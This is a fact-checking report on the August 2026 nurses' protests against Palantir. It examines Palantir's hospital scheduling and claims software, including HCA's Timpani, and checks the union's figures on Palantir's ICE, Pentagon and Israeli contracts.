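# Why Nurses Protesting in August 2026 Linked Palantir's Hospital Software to Its Surveillance and Military Contracts

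## The August 27 protests, the union and the company

On Thursday, August 27, 2026, members of National Nurses United (NNU), the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, stopped traffic in eight cities: Palo Alto and Los Angeles in California, Chicago, Washington, Portland in Maine, Asheville in North Carolina, Austin and New Orleans. Patients and members of other unions and activist groups joined them. They demanded that hospitals and elected officials immediately cut ties with Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to hospitals, immigration agents and armies. Both the marchers and the union's account of the day, *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand 'Palantir Out!'*, connected Palantir's hospital business with its immigration and military work.

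### The union, the company and the agencies

National Nurses United (NNU) has more than 225,000 members, including those in affiliated state bodies such as the California Nurses Association and the New York State Nurses Association. Ahead of the protests, the union described them in *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir* as the largest coordinated national actions that its nurses and their allies had yet organised against the company. NNU represents nurses at some hospitals of HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital operator in the country, and at MaineHealth, a hospital system based in Portland. Both are Palantir customers. The union bargains with these employers over issues including staffing, so its members have first-hand knowledge of how their wards run and also a stake in the argument.

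Palantir makes software that connects an organisation's separate databases so that staff can search and analyse them together. The customer normally supplies the data, and Palantir supplies the tools and often the engineers who adapt them to the customer's work. The investor Peter Thiel founded the company in 2003 with several partners, and Alex Karp is its chief executive. National Nurses United points out in its press material that both men are billionaires. In *Palantir is really toxic*, an interview for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Vorkul noted that the company's American customers include the military, the intelligence services and the immigration authorities. Hospitals use the software for work such as scheduling.

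US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the immigration agency at the centre of the nurses' complaint, arrests, detains and deports immigrants. The union often names it together with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the border. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security.

The states and the federal government jointly run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Enrollees must provide personal details, including their home address, and the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) holds records on enrollees across the country. Medicaid officials gave ICE data on millions of people, and ICE then shared data with Palantir.

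For hospital records, the relevant law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It limits how hospitals, insurers and the contractors who handle patient information for them may use and disclose it. HIPAA generally stops applying once a record has lawfully reached a body the law does not cover, such as a police force. The Medicaid data that ICE received came from the government, not from a hospital's Palantir system. The two sets of records are easy to confuse because both concern patients and Palantir is mentioned in connection with both.

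The union argues that Palantir's software lets hospital companies take staffing decisions away from the people on the ward and run shifts with too few nurses. It also argues that Palantir helps ICE find people to arrest, partly by using improperly obtained Medicaid data, and supplies the American and Israeli militaries, so no hospital should do business with it.

The complaints about Palantir's scheduling tool and about its work for ICE could each be valid without the other, but NNU also linked them through money. Jamie Brown, the union's president, contrasted the cost of immigration enforcement with the cuts to federal health spending in H.R. 1, the 2025 budget law. She said that public resources should go to working people, not to billionaires and their companies.

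### Where the nurses went

In Palo Alto, nurses protested against Palantir itself. Cathy Kennedy, another of NNU's presidents, told the broadcaster Sonali Kolhatkar that two buses of nurses drove down from Sacramento and met colleagues from Oakland and San Francisco, along with allies from other groups. They carried signs and enormous sticking plasters with slogans about cutting Palantir out. In Kolhatkar's rough transcript of the interview, *Why are nurses protesting AI surveillance company Palantir*, Kennedy called Palo Alto the home of Palantir's headquarters, but the company moved its headquarters out of the city in 2020, though it kept an office there.

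In Chicago, nurses gathered at noon outside the Cook County pension fund's building at 70 West Madison Street because they wanted the fund to sell its Palantir shares, which the union valued at $28 million. The figure appeared in *Chicago nurses plan downtown protest against Palantir*, a Fox 32 Chicago preview based on information from NNU. Palantir had not responded to the station's request for comment when the preview was published. Protesters blocked West Madison Street for about 15 minutes, according to Harrison (2026), in *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation*, a report for the left-wing labour paper People's World. One speaker, a nurse of 15 years at Cook County Hospital who gave only her first name, Elizabeth, wanted pension money invested in local communities instead of war. Of all the protest sites, this one had the clearest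 connection to the protesters, since part of the money in the fund is nurses' retirement savings.

The Austin protest's target had the least direct link to Palantir. Protesters marched down South Congress Avenue to the offices of 8VC, a venture capital firm. Monica Gonzalez, an NNU member, told the Austin public radio station KUT, whose story is also available as KWBU's *Nurses in Austin join nationwide protest against AI firm Palantir's role* (2026), that they chose 8VC because Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder and managing partner of the firm, was also one of the founders of Palantir. Protesters blocked lanes of the avenue and covered the front of the building with posters and stickers, some shaped like bandages. Greg Casar, the area's Democratic congressman, spoke mostly about jobs and about billionaires who want to be trillionaires, and told the crowd to keep resisting AI in healthcare and in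 society at large.

After the speeches, Jake Medwell, another co-founder of the firm, came outside and told the protesters that they should have done their research. "8VC has nothing to do with Palantir," he said. He said the only connection was that one of his partners had happened to start Palantir years ago.

Medwell and Gonzalez agree on the facts. Both focus on Lonsdale, and Gonzalez did not allege that 8VC runs or owns Palantir. They disagree about whether Lonsdale's history makes his present firm a fair place to protest. Protesting there was an indirect way to put pressure on a hospital, especially since HCA operates the St. David's hospitals in Central Texas and Gonzalez's own complaint was about Timpani, a nurse scheduling tool that HCA uses. But the protest did get Palantir and one of its founders named in the same local news story.

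HCA was also the local connection in Asheville because it owns Mission Hospital, where NNU has a chapter. The protest was downtown, where marchers blocked Broadway Street for several minutes on the afternoon of the 27th, according to an Asheville Citizen Times story that Cardinal & Pine also ran as *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC’s Mission Hospital* (2026). Jeffrey Burroughs, a city council candidate, was the only politician present. He compared the protest to the recent local outcry over Flock Safety, which sells surveillance cameras, and spoke of residents' rights against unreasonable searches.

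Reports from the other four cities give less detail. In Washington, nurses and allies marched and held a rally. One of the speakers was April Ma of UE, a union whose members include graduate workers (UE, 2026). In May, nurses at Maine Medical Center in Portland had called on MaineHealth to cancel its Palantir contract. At a press conference, one of them, Andrew Gesler, complained that the hospital system had not explained what the contract involved (Bangor Daily News, *Nurses demand Maine Health cancel contract with Palantir*, 2026). The account of the August protests in Portland, Los Angeles and New Orleans comes from the nurses' union and does not give their exact locations.

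The protest sites that reporters or the union identified were at the company, a shareholder, a founder's new firm and a busy street, and none was a hospital. These choices fit a campaign to make association with Palantir embarrassing, an aim the union indicated when it wrote that protests had already made the brand "politically toxic". They fit less well with a dispute about rosters, which nurses would more usually take to their employer.

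### Shoes, umbrellas and headcounts

In each city the nurses laid out 50 pairs of baby shoes in the road, one pair for every ten babies detained by federal agents since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The union counts about 500 such babies. Next to the shoes were large images of notes written by children in detention. National Nurses United puts the number of detained children at more than 6,000, and its invitation to the Chicago event, *Join union nurses’ Palantir Out Day of Action in Chicago*, gives the figure as 6,200.

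These are totals for detentions by ICE and CBP. NNU has not published how many of the arrests involved Palantir's software, but it wrote in the Chicago invitation that Palantir's apps had allowed ICE to imprison all of the people counted. The union can support with documents only the narrower claim that ICE uses Palantir to find people. The shoes on Broadway Street gave viewers some idea of the scale of child detention, but little information about Palantir's share in it.

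The nurses also carried big red umbrellas with black-and-white eyes on them. The union meant the eyes to show that nurses were watching Palantir. Rebecca Speas, a nurse in the cardiac unit at Mission Hospital, gave the Asheville reporter the same explanation.

Almost all of this imagery belongs to the immigration half of the union's case, as does the chant "no ICE, no war, no Palantir," which reporters heard in nearly the same words in Austin, Chicago and Asheville. The bandages referred to nursing, but no prop represented a short-staffed ward, perhaps only because short staffing is harder to show in a photograph. The staffing complaint came up in speeches and interviews instead.

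The number of participants is uncertain. The union says hundreds of registered nurses took part across the eight cities. KUT reported dozens of protesters in Austin but did not say how many were nurses. These figures are compatible, since 50 people in each of eight cities would make 400. Palo Alto appears to have drawn more than 50, because Kennedy's two buses would have brought perhaps a hundred people from Sacramento alone if both were full. Even a generous estimate of the total is a small fraction of one per cent of NNU's membership. The blockades were brief, and although NNU called them civil disobedience, the reports from Austin and Asheville mention no arrests. The protests were designed to attract media coverage, so the coverage is a fair part of what they achieved.

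### How the press told it

That coverage varied a lot from place to place. *D.C. area nurses join nationwide protests over sharing of health data* (2026), from the Washington public radio station WAMU, focused on government data. It summarised the nurses as arguing that Palantir's technology helps ICE track down immigrants through Medicaid records, and supported this with court filings on what ICE had passed to the company. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions hospital staffing.

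Coverage in Asheville nearly reversed that emphasis, with a headline about AI software at the local hospital and Palantir's partnership with HCA directly beneath it. Palantir's work for ICE and the armed forces appeared as something that distressed the nurses. KUT's headline was also about Palantir's role in healthcare, although the crowd at the protest it covered was chanting about ICE and war and holding up baby shoes. The most likely reason is that each outlet led with the local angle. HCA runs hospitals in and around both Asheville and Austin, while the federal agencies are in Washington.

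Outlets closer to the labour movement tended to cover both Palantir's hospital software and its immigration enforcement work. Harrison put ICE surveillance before hospital automation in the People's World headline, then described the company's "dual roles" as the nurses' central concern. UE told its members that NNU had organised the day to draw attention to scheduling and staffing software, and mentioned deportation further down. On the left-leaning Real News Network, Alvarez (2026) linked the two issues with the phrase "Big Tech and Big Brother" in *'Purge Palantir!'* and interviewed three nurses, one of them from Kansas City, which was not among the eight cities.

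NNU's August 27 release put ICE before hospitals. The line beneath its headline is about ICE, its second paragraph mentions the ELITE application that agents use to find people, and it discusses hospitals in detail only after a series of statements from allied groups. The outlets that led with hospital software therefore did not follow the union's order. They chose the part that affected their own readers, which is also the part nurses can speak about as witnesses, since they know how many colleagues worked the last shift but have no special knowledge of what an ICE agent sees on a screen.

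NNU marched again at the end of September, on San Francisco's Market Street. Gazetteer SF's *Nurses union takes to Market Street to demand ‘Palantir out!’* (2026) led with hospital software and listed the grievances as AI interference in staffing, bed placement and patient data. One local story is not enough to show that the union had changed its emphasis, since the emphasis may have been the reporter's.

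The Asheville story is the only one of these reports to include a hospital's answer at any length. The Citizen Times also disclosed in it that the paper's owner has its own deal with Palantir, which uses customer data to automate some of the shopping links in the company's articles. A spokesperson for Mission Hospital said that it does not use Timpani, which casts doubt on the headline's reference to software "at" the hospital. Speas said that she and her colleagues had been told the same, and that they were marching partly to keep the software out.

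## What Palantir's software does in American hospitals

Timpani, the scheduling tool that Mission Hospital denies using, is one of several products that American hospitals have developed with Palantir or bought from it. Others help assign patients to beds, draft letters to insurers or search medical notes for unbilled work. *Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a factsheet by Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee, which both want hospitals to drop the company, puts health care at about 7 per cent of Palantir's 2024 revenue, or roughly $194 million.

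### From separate records to a recommendation

A big hospital's electronic health record holds patients' notes and test results, while other systems hold bed assignments, staff rosters, operating-room bookings and bills. Palantir's first two hospital customers, in 2021, were Cleveland Clinic in Ohio and Tampa General in Florida. Its engineers told CNBC (2023) that they were surprised to find staff there managing some of this information with spreadsheets and whiteboards.

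A Palantir platform called Foundry first connects the hospital's databases. Engineers then match the entries to a common model of the hospital, which the company calls an ontology. The model can link a patient's record to a bed, the bed to a ward, and the ward to the nurses on its roster. A manager can then see on one screen information she once had to call around to get.

Hospitals also use the software for forecasting. Cleveland Clinic staff use their system, called the Virtual Command Center, to view and predict free beds, patient demand, staffing and operating-room schedules. One day in early 2023, the clinic's emergency department warned that it could not take all the patients on their way. The software was predicting a large number of discharges, so Rita Pappas, the doctor in charge of admissions and transfers, persuaded the department to accept them, and everyone got a bed. Pappas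 described this to CNBC as a success. As is usual with the software, it supplied a prediction and a person acted on it.

A newer product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), adds language models that can read free text and write drafts. SoftwareOne's sales listing *AIP for Hospital Claims Denials Management* describes a Palantir tool that analyses an insurer's refusal of a claim, pulls supporting evidence from the patient's chart and drafts an appeal that follows the insurer's guidelines. Case managers can also use the tool to check whether a chart justifies the level of care.

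The records the software uses depend on the task, which affects how much a hospital's system could reveal about its patients. Writing an appeal letter requires one named patient's chart, whereas scheduling nurses can rely largely on staff records and expected patient numbers.

### Tampa General, MaineHealth and Cone Health

Tampa General uses Palantir's software more broadly than any other customer whose system is publicly known in any detail. It began using Palantir's Foundry in 2021 and has since extended the company's software to more than a dozen clinical and operational areas, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *A look at Tampa General's partnership with Palantir*. Tampa General Hospital (2024) listed bed placement, patient itineraries and staffing allocation among them. Nurse managers use one tool to find colleagues who are free for a shift. Another tracks patients with sepsis,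 a dangerous reaction to infection, and helps clinicians check that treatment is on course.

The hospital has also built its own tools on the platform. When a cyberattack took its blood supplier offline in the summer of 2024, staff built an application in a couple of hours to track the blood in stock, where it had to go and which units would expire first. They then gave the application to the state of Florida. Scott Arnold, the hospital's chief information officer, described this in MedCity News' *How Tampa General Hospital's Partnership with Palantir Is Shortening Its Innovation Timelines* (2025), and said he thinks the premium Palantir charges is worth paying.

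Only one use of Palantir's software at MaineHealth is known. On July 22, 2026, the day before a union rally, MaineHealth (2026) said that it uses a Palantir product on behalf of patients whose insurers have denied them coverage. The Maine AFL-CIO, the state's labour federation, describes much the same use, automated communication with insurance companies, and says the contract dates from 2025 or earlier. A month after MaineHealth's statement, nurses were still complaining of secrecy, and National Nurses United wrote that MaineHealth had refused to explain how it protects the data of patients and staff.

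Neither side has said that MaineHealth uses Palantir's software to schedule nurses, so the union's staffing complaint is not known to apply in Portland. The concern about patient information is better founded there, because a tool used in disputes with insurers over a patient's care would normally need access to that patient's chart.

New York City's public hospitals used Palantir for billing until they dropped the contract in 2026. They had paid the company nearly $4 million since 2023, partly to scan patients' notes automatically for charges the hospitals had missed, according to contract papers obtained by The Intercept (2026).

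Much less is known about Cone Health, a hospital system in North Carolina. STAT (2024) named it among the Palantir customers that Nebraska Medicine called for references before signing its own deal. This shows that Cone was a customer, but not what it had bought. Medicare4All's *Take action*, a petition to get Palantir out of hospitals, accuses Cone and HCA of "automating unsafe staffing", but it doesn't name a product or a ward, so it offers little support for such a specific charge.

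### How Timpani writes a roster

HCA's innovation department started work on Timpani with Palantir in January 2023. The campaigners' factsheet credits Palantir with designing it, while HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* describes it as a tool HCA developed in-house "in collaboration with Palantir".

The inputs start with the nurses. Each has a "talent profile" recording the roles she can fill, together with her preferences about when to work. Timpani combines these with the hospital's scheduling rules and a forecast of how many patients each unit will have. The generator then runs through millions of possible arrangements and puts forward the best one it finds, according to HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025). Cost is in the calculation as well. MEDITECH's *HCA Healthcare's Michael Schlosser, MD, Senior VP of Care Transformation and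 Innovation*, a summary of a talk by the executive in charge, describes the result as a schedule that balances costs, patient demand and staff requests. (MEDITECH supplies HCA's electronic health records.)

What counts as "best" depends on the goals HCA sets for the program. If the forecast for a ward is 24 patients, the roster needs six nurses under a rule of one nurse to every four patients, but only four under a rule of one to six. A manager or an executive chooses that ratio, and the software and the forecast are the same either way. HCA's public accounts of Timpani do not give the ratios it uses or the weight it puts on cost, the two settings from which a nurse would learn most about her next shift.

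The software mainly produces the unit's schedule for the weeks ahead. The factsheet also lists a "Day-of Assignment Workflow" among the names for HCA's system, which suggests that it is also used for decisions on the day. That would fit what Monica Gonzalez, the NNU member who spoke in Austin, told KWBU. She complained that HCA uses Timpani for patient assignments as well as staffing, and that it sometimes leaves nurses short-staffed.

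A nurse manager reviews each schedule before it takes effect, and HCA's managers have often made changes. In *AI at Scale* (2026), an interview for the health policy research organisation KFF, Michael Schlosser called Timpani "a little bit of a cautionary tale". He said managers had trouble accepting its schedules and edited them to resemble the ones they would have written. The designers had not recognised how much a roster depends on personal relationships between managers and their teams, he said, and HCA was losing some of the expected time savings as a result. He still expects the tool to solve a big problem in the long term.

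By then Timpani had reached 130 of HCA's roughly 190 hospitals, up from nine in 2023. NNU's affiliate represents nurses at 19 HCA hospitals.

### "A skeleton crew"

Rebecca Speas, the Mission Hospital nurse who spoke at the Asheville protest, said in a story carried by Cardinal & Pine that Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" for a shift and does not account for nurses' specialised training. Training matters because a cardiac ward can have the right number of nurses on duty but none trained on a particular device.

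National Nurses United's third criticism is that Timpani moves staffing decisions from a hospital's own managers to an office in Nashville, where HCA has its headquarters. In the union's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026), Valerie Jean, a nurse at an HCA hospital in Florida, says she expects HCA to use AI to justify further staffing cuts. She thinks the remedy for short staffing is to hire more nurses.

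Nancy Lindell, a spokesperson for Mission's parent system, replied that the union describes Timpani inaccurately. She said that HCA nurses helped create the tool, and that it does not make scheduling decisions independently or use patient data.

The reply about training has some support, because several of HCA's descriptions going back to 2023 mention the talent profiles and the matching of skills to units. These descriptions show what HCA designed the tool to do, but it may still match nurses poorly to a particular ward if the profiles are out of date or not detailed enough. Schlosser's admission that the system missed "nuance" makes this more plausible. However, Speas works at a hospital that by HCA's account does not run Timpani, so her criticism is probably second-hand. A complaint with dates and numbers from a nurse whose own roster came from the tool would be stronger evidence.

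HCA's argument about managers' independence is stronger than NNU's, at least formally. Managers can override the schedule, as Schlosser's complaints about their edits show, and NNU overstates its case when it describes an anonymous office replacing them. But the union's concern has some basis. Ben Spears leads the product's development from Nashville, and its rules apply across more than a hundred hospitals. Schlosser said he wanted to deploy clinical staff "uniformly", and he counted managers' changes as lost value. Managers who know that headquarters sees their edits that way may make fewer of them, even though they are still allowed to make them.

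Nurses took part in the design. HCA's team began with staff at a hospital in Orlando, who asked it to prioritize the mix of experience and licences on a unit. One of the two HCA staff who presented the project at a Palantir event in 2023 was a registered nurse. But much of the problem the team set out to solve was the hours that nurse leaders spent writing rosters. A tool can save them that time and still do nothing for a bedside nurse who complains that there are too few colleagues on the roster.

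The claim about patient data is true only in a narrow sense, if at all. HCA lists predicted patient volumes among the inputs, and according to MEDITECH's summary, Timpani matches staff to "patient needs and risk profiles". Lindell may have meant that the tool does not handle identifiable records, which is possible if it receives only counts and averages. HCA may also have changed the design since Schlosser's talk, when Timpani was live in nine hospitals. Either way, forecasting patient numbers requires some information about patients.

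### Timpani and HCA Inspire

NNU calls the tool "Timpani, otherwise known as HCA Inspire" in its press releases. Lindell said that Timpani and Inspire are separate applications. Mission uses Inspire, and Speas said that nurses there see the name Timpani when Inspire updates or shows an error.

HCA's own publications largely explain this. Inspire is mainly a staff communication app, which HCA offers to all its American employees. In the App Store listing for *HCA Inspire*, HCA Healthcare describes social-media-like feeds and workplace announcements, and says that staff with a profile in another program, My Scheduler, can also look up their shifts. In its 2025 article about Timpani, HCA Healthcare wrote that the tool's mobile version "lives on the HCA Inspire App".

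Timpani creates schedules, and nurses at Timpani hospitals see them on their phones through the Inspire app. NNU is wrong to treat the two as one product, but a nurse who opens Inspire to check a Timpani schedule could easily make the same mistake.

The error messages at Mission probably have the same cause. If HCA puts one app on every employee's phone, and that app contains the Timpani component, the name could appear at a hospital that has never used Timpani to make a roster. Or HCA may have begun preparing Mission for the tool, which would fit Speas's account that management told the nurses Timpani is not in their hospital "yet". The messages aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. A record of which program generated Mission's last few rosters would be, and HCA could easily produce one.

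### A fifth of the country's hospital beds

In its August press release, NNU stated as fact that Palantir "manages more than one-fifth of U.S. hospital beds". In its April release, NNU had attributed to a Palantir executive the claim that the company's software was managing 21 per cent of beds by August 2024.

The campaigners' factsheet attributes the 21 per cent figure to company executives and cites an April 2025 Forbes article by Amy Feldman, although the web address beside the citation belongs to a different Forbes article. Feldman's article was about a lawsuit Palantir had filed against two former employees. Best of AI's *Palantir Sues Y Combinator Startup Guardian AI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* (2025), a short summary of her article, gives the same figure and date. The figure therefore appears to come from Palantir, which has an interest in appearing large.

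The company has given several other figures. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CNBC in 2023 that Palantir was "at 13% of beds". In February 2025 a spokesperson told MedCity News that it worked with more than 30 per cent of American providers, measured by beds. Two conference biographies of its health care executives measure its share by admissions. The Milken Institute's biography of Jeremy David gives more than 16 per cent of US admissions, and ViVE's biography of Drew Goldstein gives more than 17 per cent. One-fifth is well within the range of Palantir's claims and below the latest dated one.

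Readers will take "manages" to mean that the software decides which patient goes into which bed. It helps do that at Tampa General and Cleveland Clinic, but at HCA, Timpani schedules nurses, and at MaineHealth the known product deals with insurance denials. If Palantir counts every bed belonging to a customer, which is the simplest way to reach such totals, the count includes even the beds at Mission. The evidence supports saying that hospital groups with at least a fifth of the country's beds buy something from Palantir, though even that relies on the company's word.

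### Results, and who measured them

Nearly all the figures on the software's effects come from Palantir or the hospitals that bought it. Cleveland Clinic's main campus accepted 8 per cent more transfers from other hospitals in roughly the first three months after the software's launch there in March 2023. Tampa General's chief medical officer, Peggy Duggan, told CNBC that the hospital's sepsis work had cut early deaths by about half. In Palantir's *PLTR Q2 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), an executive told investors that the company had helped the same hospital shorten patients' stays by 30 per cent.

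These would be large benefits, especially the sepsis result. But Duggan and the executive gave no comparison with similar hospitals that lacked the software, and a hospital that buys a sepsis monitor usually changes its sepsis care in other ways at the same time. The figures also don't measure nurses' workload. Shorter stays free beds. If new patients fill them, each nurse handles more admissions and discharges per shift, and the patients who remain are sicker on average.

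Spears said in 2023 that managers using Timpani spent one hour a month writing a schedule, down from between 10 and 20, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*. Schlosser's later remarks about managers rewriting the schedules suggest that the saving shrank as the tool spread. HCA also reports granting 98 per cent of nurses' requests for particular days off. It gave the same figure when Timpani was in nine hospitals and again in 2025, after a much wider rollout, so it may describe only the early sites. The figure also doesn't measure whether nurses' shifts are fully staffed.

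The union's evidence is even weaker in one respect, because it consists of statements by nurses and includes no figures on staffing before and after Timpani. The evidence about beds has the same weakness. Jennifer Lloyd, a nurse with the Adventist Health system in California, told Gazetteer SF in September that Palantir's software often puts patients into infection rooms they do not need, leaving none for patients who do. Her complaint is precise and plausible, but she did not name the hospital, and Adventist is not on the factsheet's list of known customers, which the factsheet calls incomplete. Many of the nurses at the same march were unsure whether their own hospital used Palantir.

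HCA could probably test the staffing complaint with records it already has. It introduced Timpani to its hospitals in waves over three years, so it could compare nursing hours per patient at hospitals that had the tool with hours at those that did not yet have it. Schlosser told KFF that HCA employs people to track the measurable value of each digital project.

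## The immigration, military and Israeli contracts the nurses named

The union's claims about Palantir's government work are easier to check than its claims about rosters, because federal agencies publish notices of what they buy. In its August statement, National Nurses United cited agreements of $30 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, along with $2.5 billion in federal funding from 2009 to 2025. Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because the $1 billion and $10 billion are limits on future government spending, the $30 million is the price of one piece of work, and the $2.5 billion is the total from past contracts.

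### The Homeland Security agreement and how a ceiling works

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and CBP, signed its agreement with Palantir on February 12, 2026, and can place orders under it until February 11, 2031. The agreement covers software licences, maintenance and installation for the whole department, according to the federal contract database, FPDS (2026). Palantir made the only offer, which is unsurprising because the agreement is for Palantir's own software.

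This type of contract, called a blanket purchase agreement, sets prices and terms once so that the department's agencies can place separate orders without running a new competition each time. The department commits money only when an agency places an order, according to SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI* (2026). On the day it signed, the department put the agreement's total value at $1 billion and committed no money.

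The department could spend at most $1 billion under the contract by 2031. By May 28 it had placed orders that could cost up to $186.2 million if it took up every option in them, according to HigherGov, a company that compiles federal contract records. It had made a binding commitment to pay $104.9 million of that. The nurses' union called the deal a "$1 billion contract", while Harrison, in the People's World report on the protests, wrote "up to $1 billion".

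The ceiling still matters because the department committed about a tenth of it in three and a half months, and at that rate would reach it before the end of 2028. The pace may well drop, since first orders can include a year or more of licences.

It is less clear how much of the money is for immigration enforcement, because the department also runs airport security and disaster relief. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, keeps running totals of ICE's contracts with Palantir. The total was more than $287 million in its *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026), published in March, and $435 million by June in its company profile, *Palantir Technologies Inc*. This increase so soon after the department signed suggests that ICE placed a good share of the first orders.

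### ImmigrationOS

On April 11, 2025, ICE expanded its 2022 order with Palantir for Investigative Case Management, the system its agents use to keep and search case files. ICE wrote in its public notice, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), that its deportation branch, Enforcement and Removal Operations, urgently needed an addition called the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. The agency wanted a prototype before September 25. ImmigrationOS was to help ICE select and arrest people according to its priorities, which included violent criminals and people who had overstayed their visas. It was also to track people leaving the country on their own and manage cases from identification to removal.

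ICE gave no price in the notice. The $30 million figure comes from federal records cited in Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025). NNU's description of an AI-powered system to identify immigrants for deportation is close to what ICE asked for, although ICE did not mention AI in the notice. NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* was less accurate. It said the deal would give ICE "near real-time visibility" into the movement of migrants in the United States, but ICE had used that phrase only about people deporting themselves.

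Unlike the two larger figures, the $30 million is mostly money that ICE has committed. By April 2026, ICE had obligated $150.7 million on the whole case-management order, according to government data republished in Voidly's *Palantir Technologies Inc* (2026). It could spend at most $159.4 million on the order, according to HigherGov's September 2025 figures.

The union's figure is also out of date. ICE later awarded Palantir another $29.9 million for licences and maintenance to keep ImmigrationOS running. ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (2025) dates this award to September 25, 2025. OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support* lists it as a separate change to the order, so it is not a repeat of the similarly sized April award. ICE had therefore agreed to spend up to about $60 million on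 ImmigrationOS, twice what the union said, almost a year before the protests.

Palantir worked for ICE before Trump took office. AFSC dates the first case-management contract to 2014, and Axios noted that the work continued through the Obama and Biden administrations. According to AFSC, Palantir claimed during Trump's first term that it did not help ICE's deportation branch with deportations. AFSC disputes this because ICE used another Palantir tool, FALCON, in workplace raids. The dispute does not extend to ImmigrationOS, because ICE named the deportation branch as the customer for ImmigrationOS. ELITE, the application that shows agents where to find people, is another addition to the same case-management system.

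That system may also hold records on people who are not immigrants. A log kept by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025) lists an October 2026 Wired report on court filings in a Maine class action over free speech. The filings accuse Homeland Security agents of using the system to store dossiers on people who had observed ICE operations.

### The $10 billion defence agreement

The largest agreement dates from July 31, 2025, when the Army merged 75 contracts into one. Palantir had held 15 of them directly and was a subcontractor on the other 60. For up to ten years, the Army and other parts of the Department of Defense can buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's commercial products at a volume discount. The U.S. Army (2025) said that this was the maximum and that it had not committed to spending it.

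In Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025), Danielle Moyer, an Army contracting director, said the Army must spend a guaranteed minimum, which she did not disclose, and can then leave if a competitor offers something better. The nurses cited "$10 billion" without qualification, but the Defense Department's contract notice, which HigherGov reproduces, also gave "the amount of this action" as $10,000,000,000.

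The department had obligated $414.1 million under the agreement, or 4 per cent of the ceiling, according to Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions*. The count is undated, but the latest order listed with it is from December 30, 2025. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence in government, puts the department's total obligations to Palantir at $716 million in fiscal 2025 and already nearly $1 billion partway through fiscal 2026. Ten years at that rate would come to about $10 billion, so spending may come close to the ceiling.

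Some of the purchases are ordinary administrative software. The Army ordered a year of Vantage, its data-analysis platform, for up to $68.9 million, according to HigherGov, and it also ordered software that helps units track their equipment. AFSC says the agreement also covers Maven, which combines drone footage with other data to suggest bombing targets and to track vehicles and people. Maven is much closer to what the nurses meant when they chanted about war. AFSC says the Pentagon used it to pick targets in the 2026 attacks on Iran, likely including an elementary school where at least 175 people died.

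The union's main error was about what the agreement is for. It wrote in August that the Defense Department would use Palantir's technology "to share data across federal agencies, enabling unprecedented surveillance power". It had used the same words six months earlier, in National Nurses United's *Nurses, community allies to highlight connection between ICE violence and Palantir*. But the Army announced a way of buying software, open only to agencies within the Defense Department. The HigherGov entry lists "Multiple Agencies" under "Who Can Use", which refers to who may place orders, though a reader could take it to mean data sharing. The Defense Information Systems Agency, for example, ordered trial licences for its own financial operations.

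Defence agencies could use Palantir's software to share records with one another, but the announced terms do not give ICE or any other agency outside the department access to those records.

NNU may have confused the agreement with a separate controversy. In June 2025, six weeks before the Army's announcement, the Democratic lawmakers Wyden and Ocasio-Cortez (2025) wrote to Alex Karp about press reports that Palantir was helping the government build a searchable "mega-database" of Americans' tax records. Their letter discussed data sharing across the government but focused on Palantir's work at the Internal Revenue Service.

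The union would have had a stronger and more recent example in a memo that Pentagon officials drafted on August 4, 2026, three weeks before the protests. In it, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told staff to buy up to $243.9 million of services from Palantir by the end of March 2027. The subject line was "Funding Palantir", according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. Feinberg told agencies to find uses for the software, but the memo did not include the legal justification required for a purchase without competition, as Wakeman (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*. A department official called the memo "standard practice" and said similar ones go out about other companies. It is not known whether the department has acted on the draft.

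### Seventeen years of federal money

The union's $2.5 billion total for 2009 to 2025 looks like a sum of contracts in the government's public spending records. AFSC used those records and counted more than $2.1 billion from the Defense Department and more than $287 million from ICE by early 2026, or about $2.4 billion together. If the union counted the same way, its total is the money the government committed rather than the maximum the contracts allow.

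The union's 17-year total, however, is much too low as an estimate of what Palantir has earned from the government. The company's US government revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $809 million, up 90 per cent on a year earlier, according to The Next Web. That implies about $426 million in the same quarter of 2025. Six quarters at the 2025 level would match the union's total. The Next Web also cites a count of $3.2 billion in federal obligations since 2024 alone.

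Subcontracting probably explains part of the gap. When Palantir works under another company, public records list the main award under that company's name, as with 60 of the 75 contracts the Army merged. The records also leave out classified work. The union therefore made two of Palantir's contracts sound bigger than they are and its past income sound smaller.

### The partnership with Israel's Ministry of Defense

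The Israeli agreement is far harder to check. Palantir announced it in January 2024, three months into the war in Gaza, after Karp and Peter Thiel met defence officials in Tel Aviv. Josh Harris, an executive vice president, told Bloomberg that the two sides would use the company's technology "in support of war-related missions". Neither side said which products Israel would get or gave any other details, according to *Thiel's Palantir, Israel Agree Strategic Partnership for Battle Tech* (Newman, 2024). When the union describes the partnership, it puts "war effort" in quotation marks, a phrase that appears in Newman's report and fairly summarises what Harris said.

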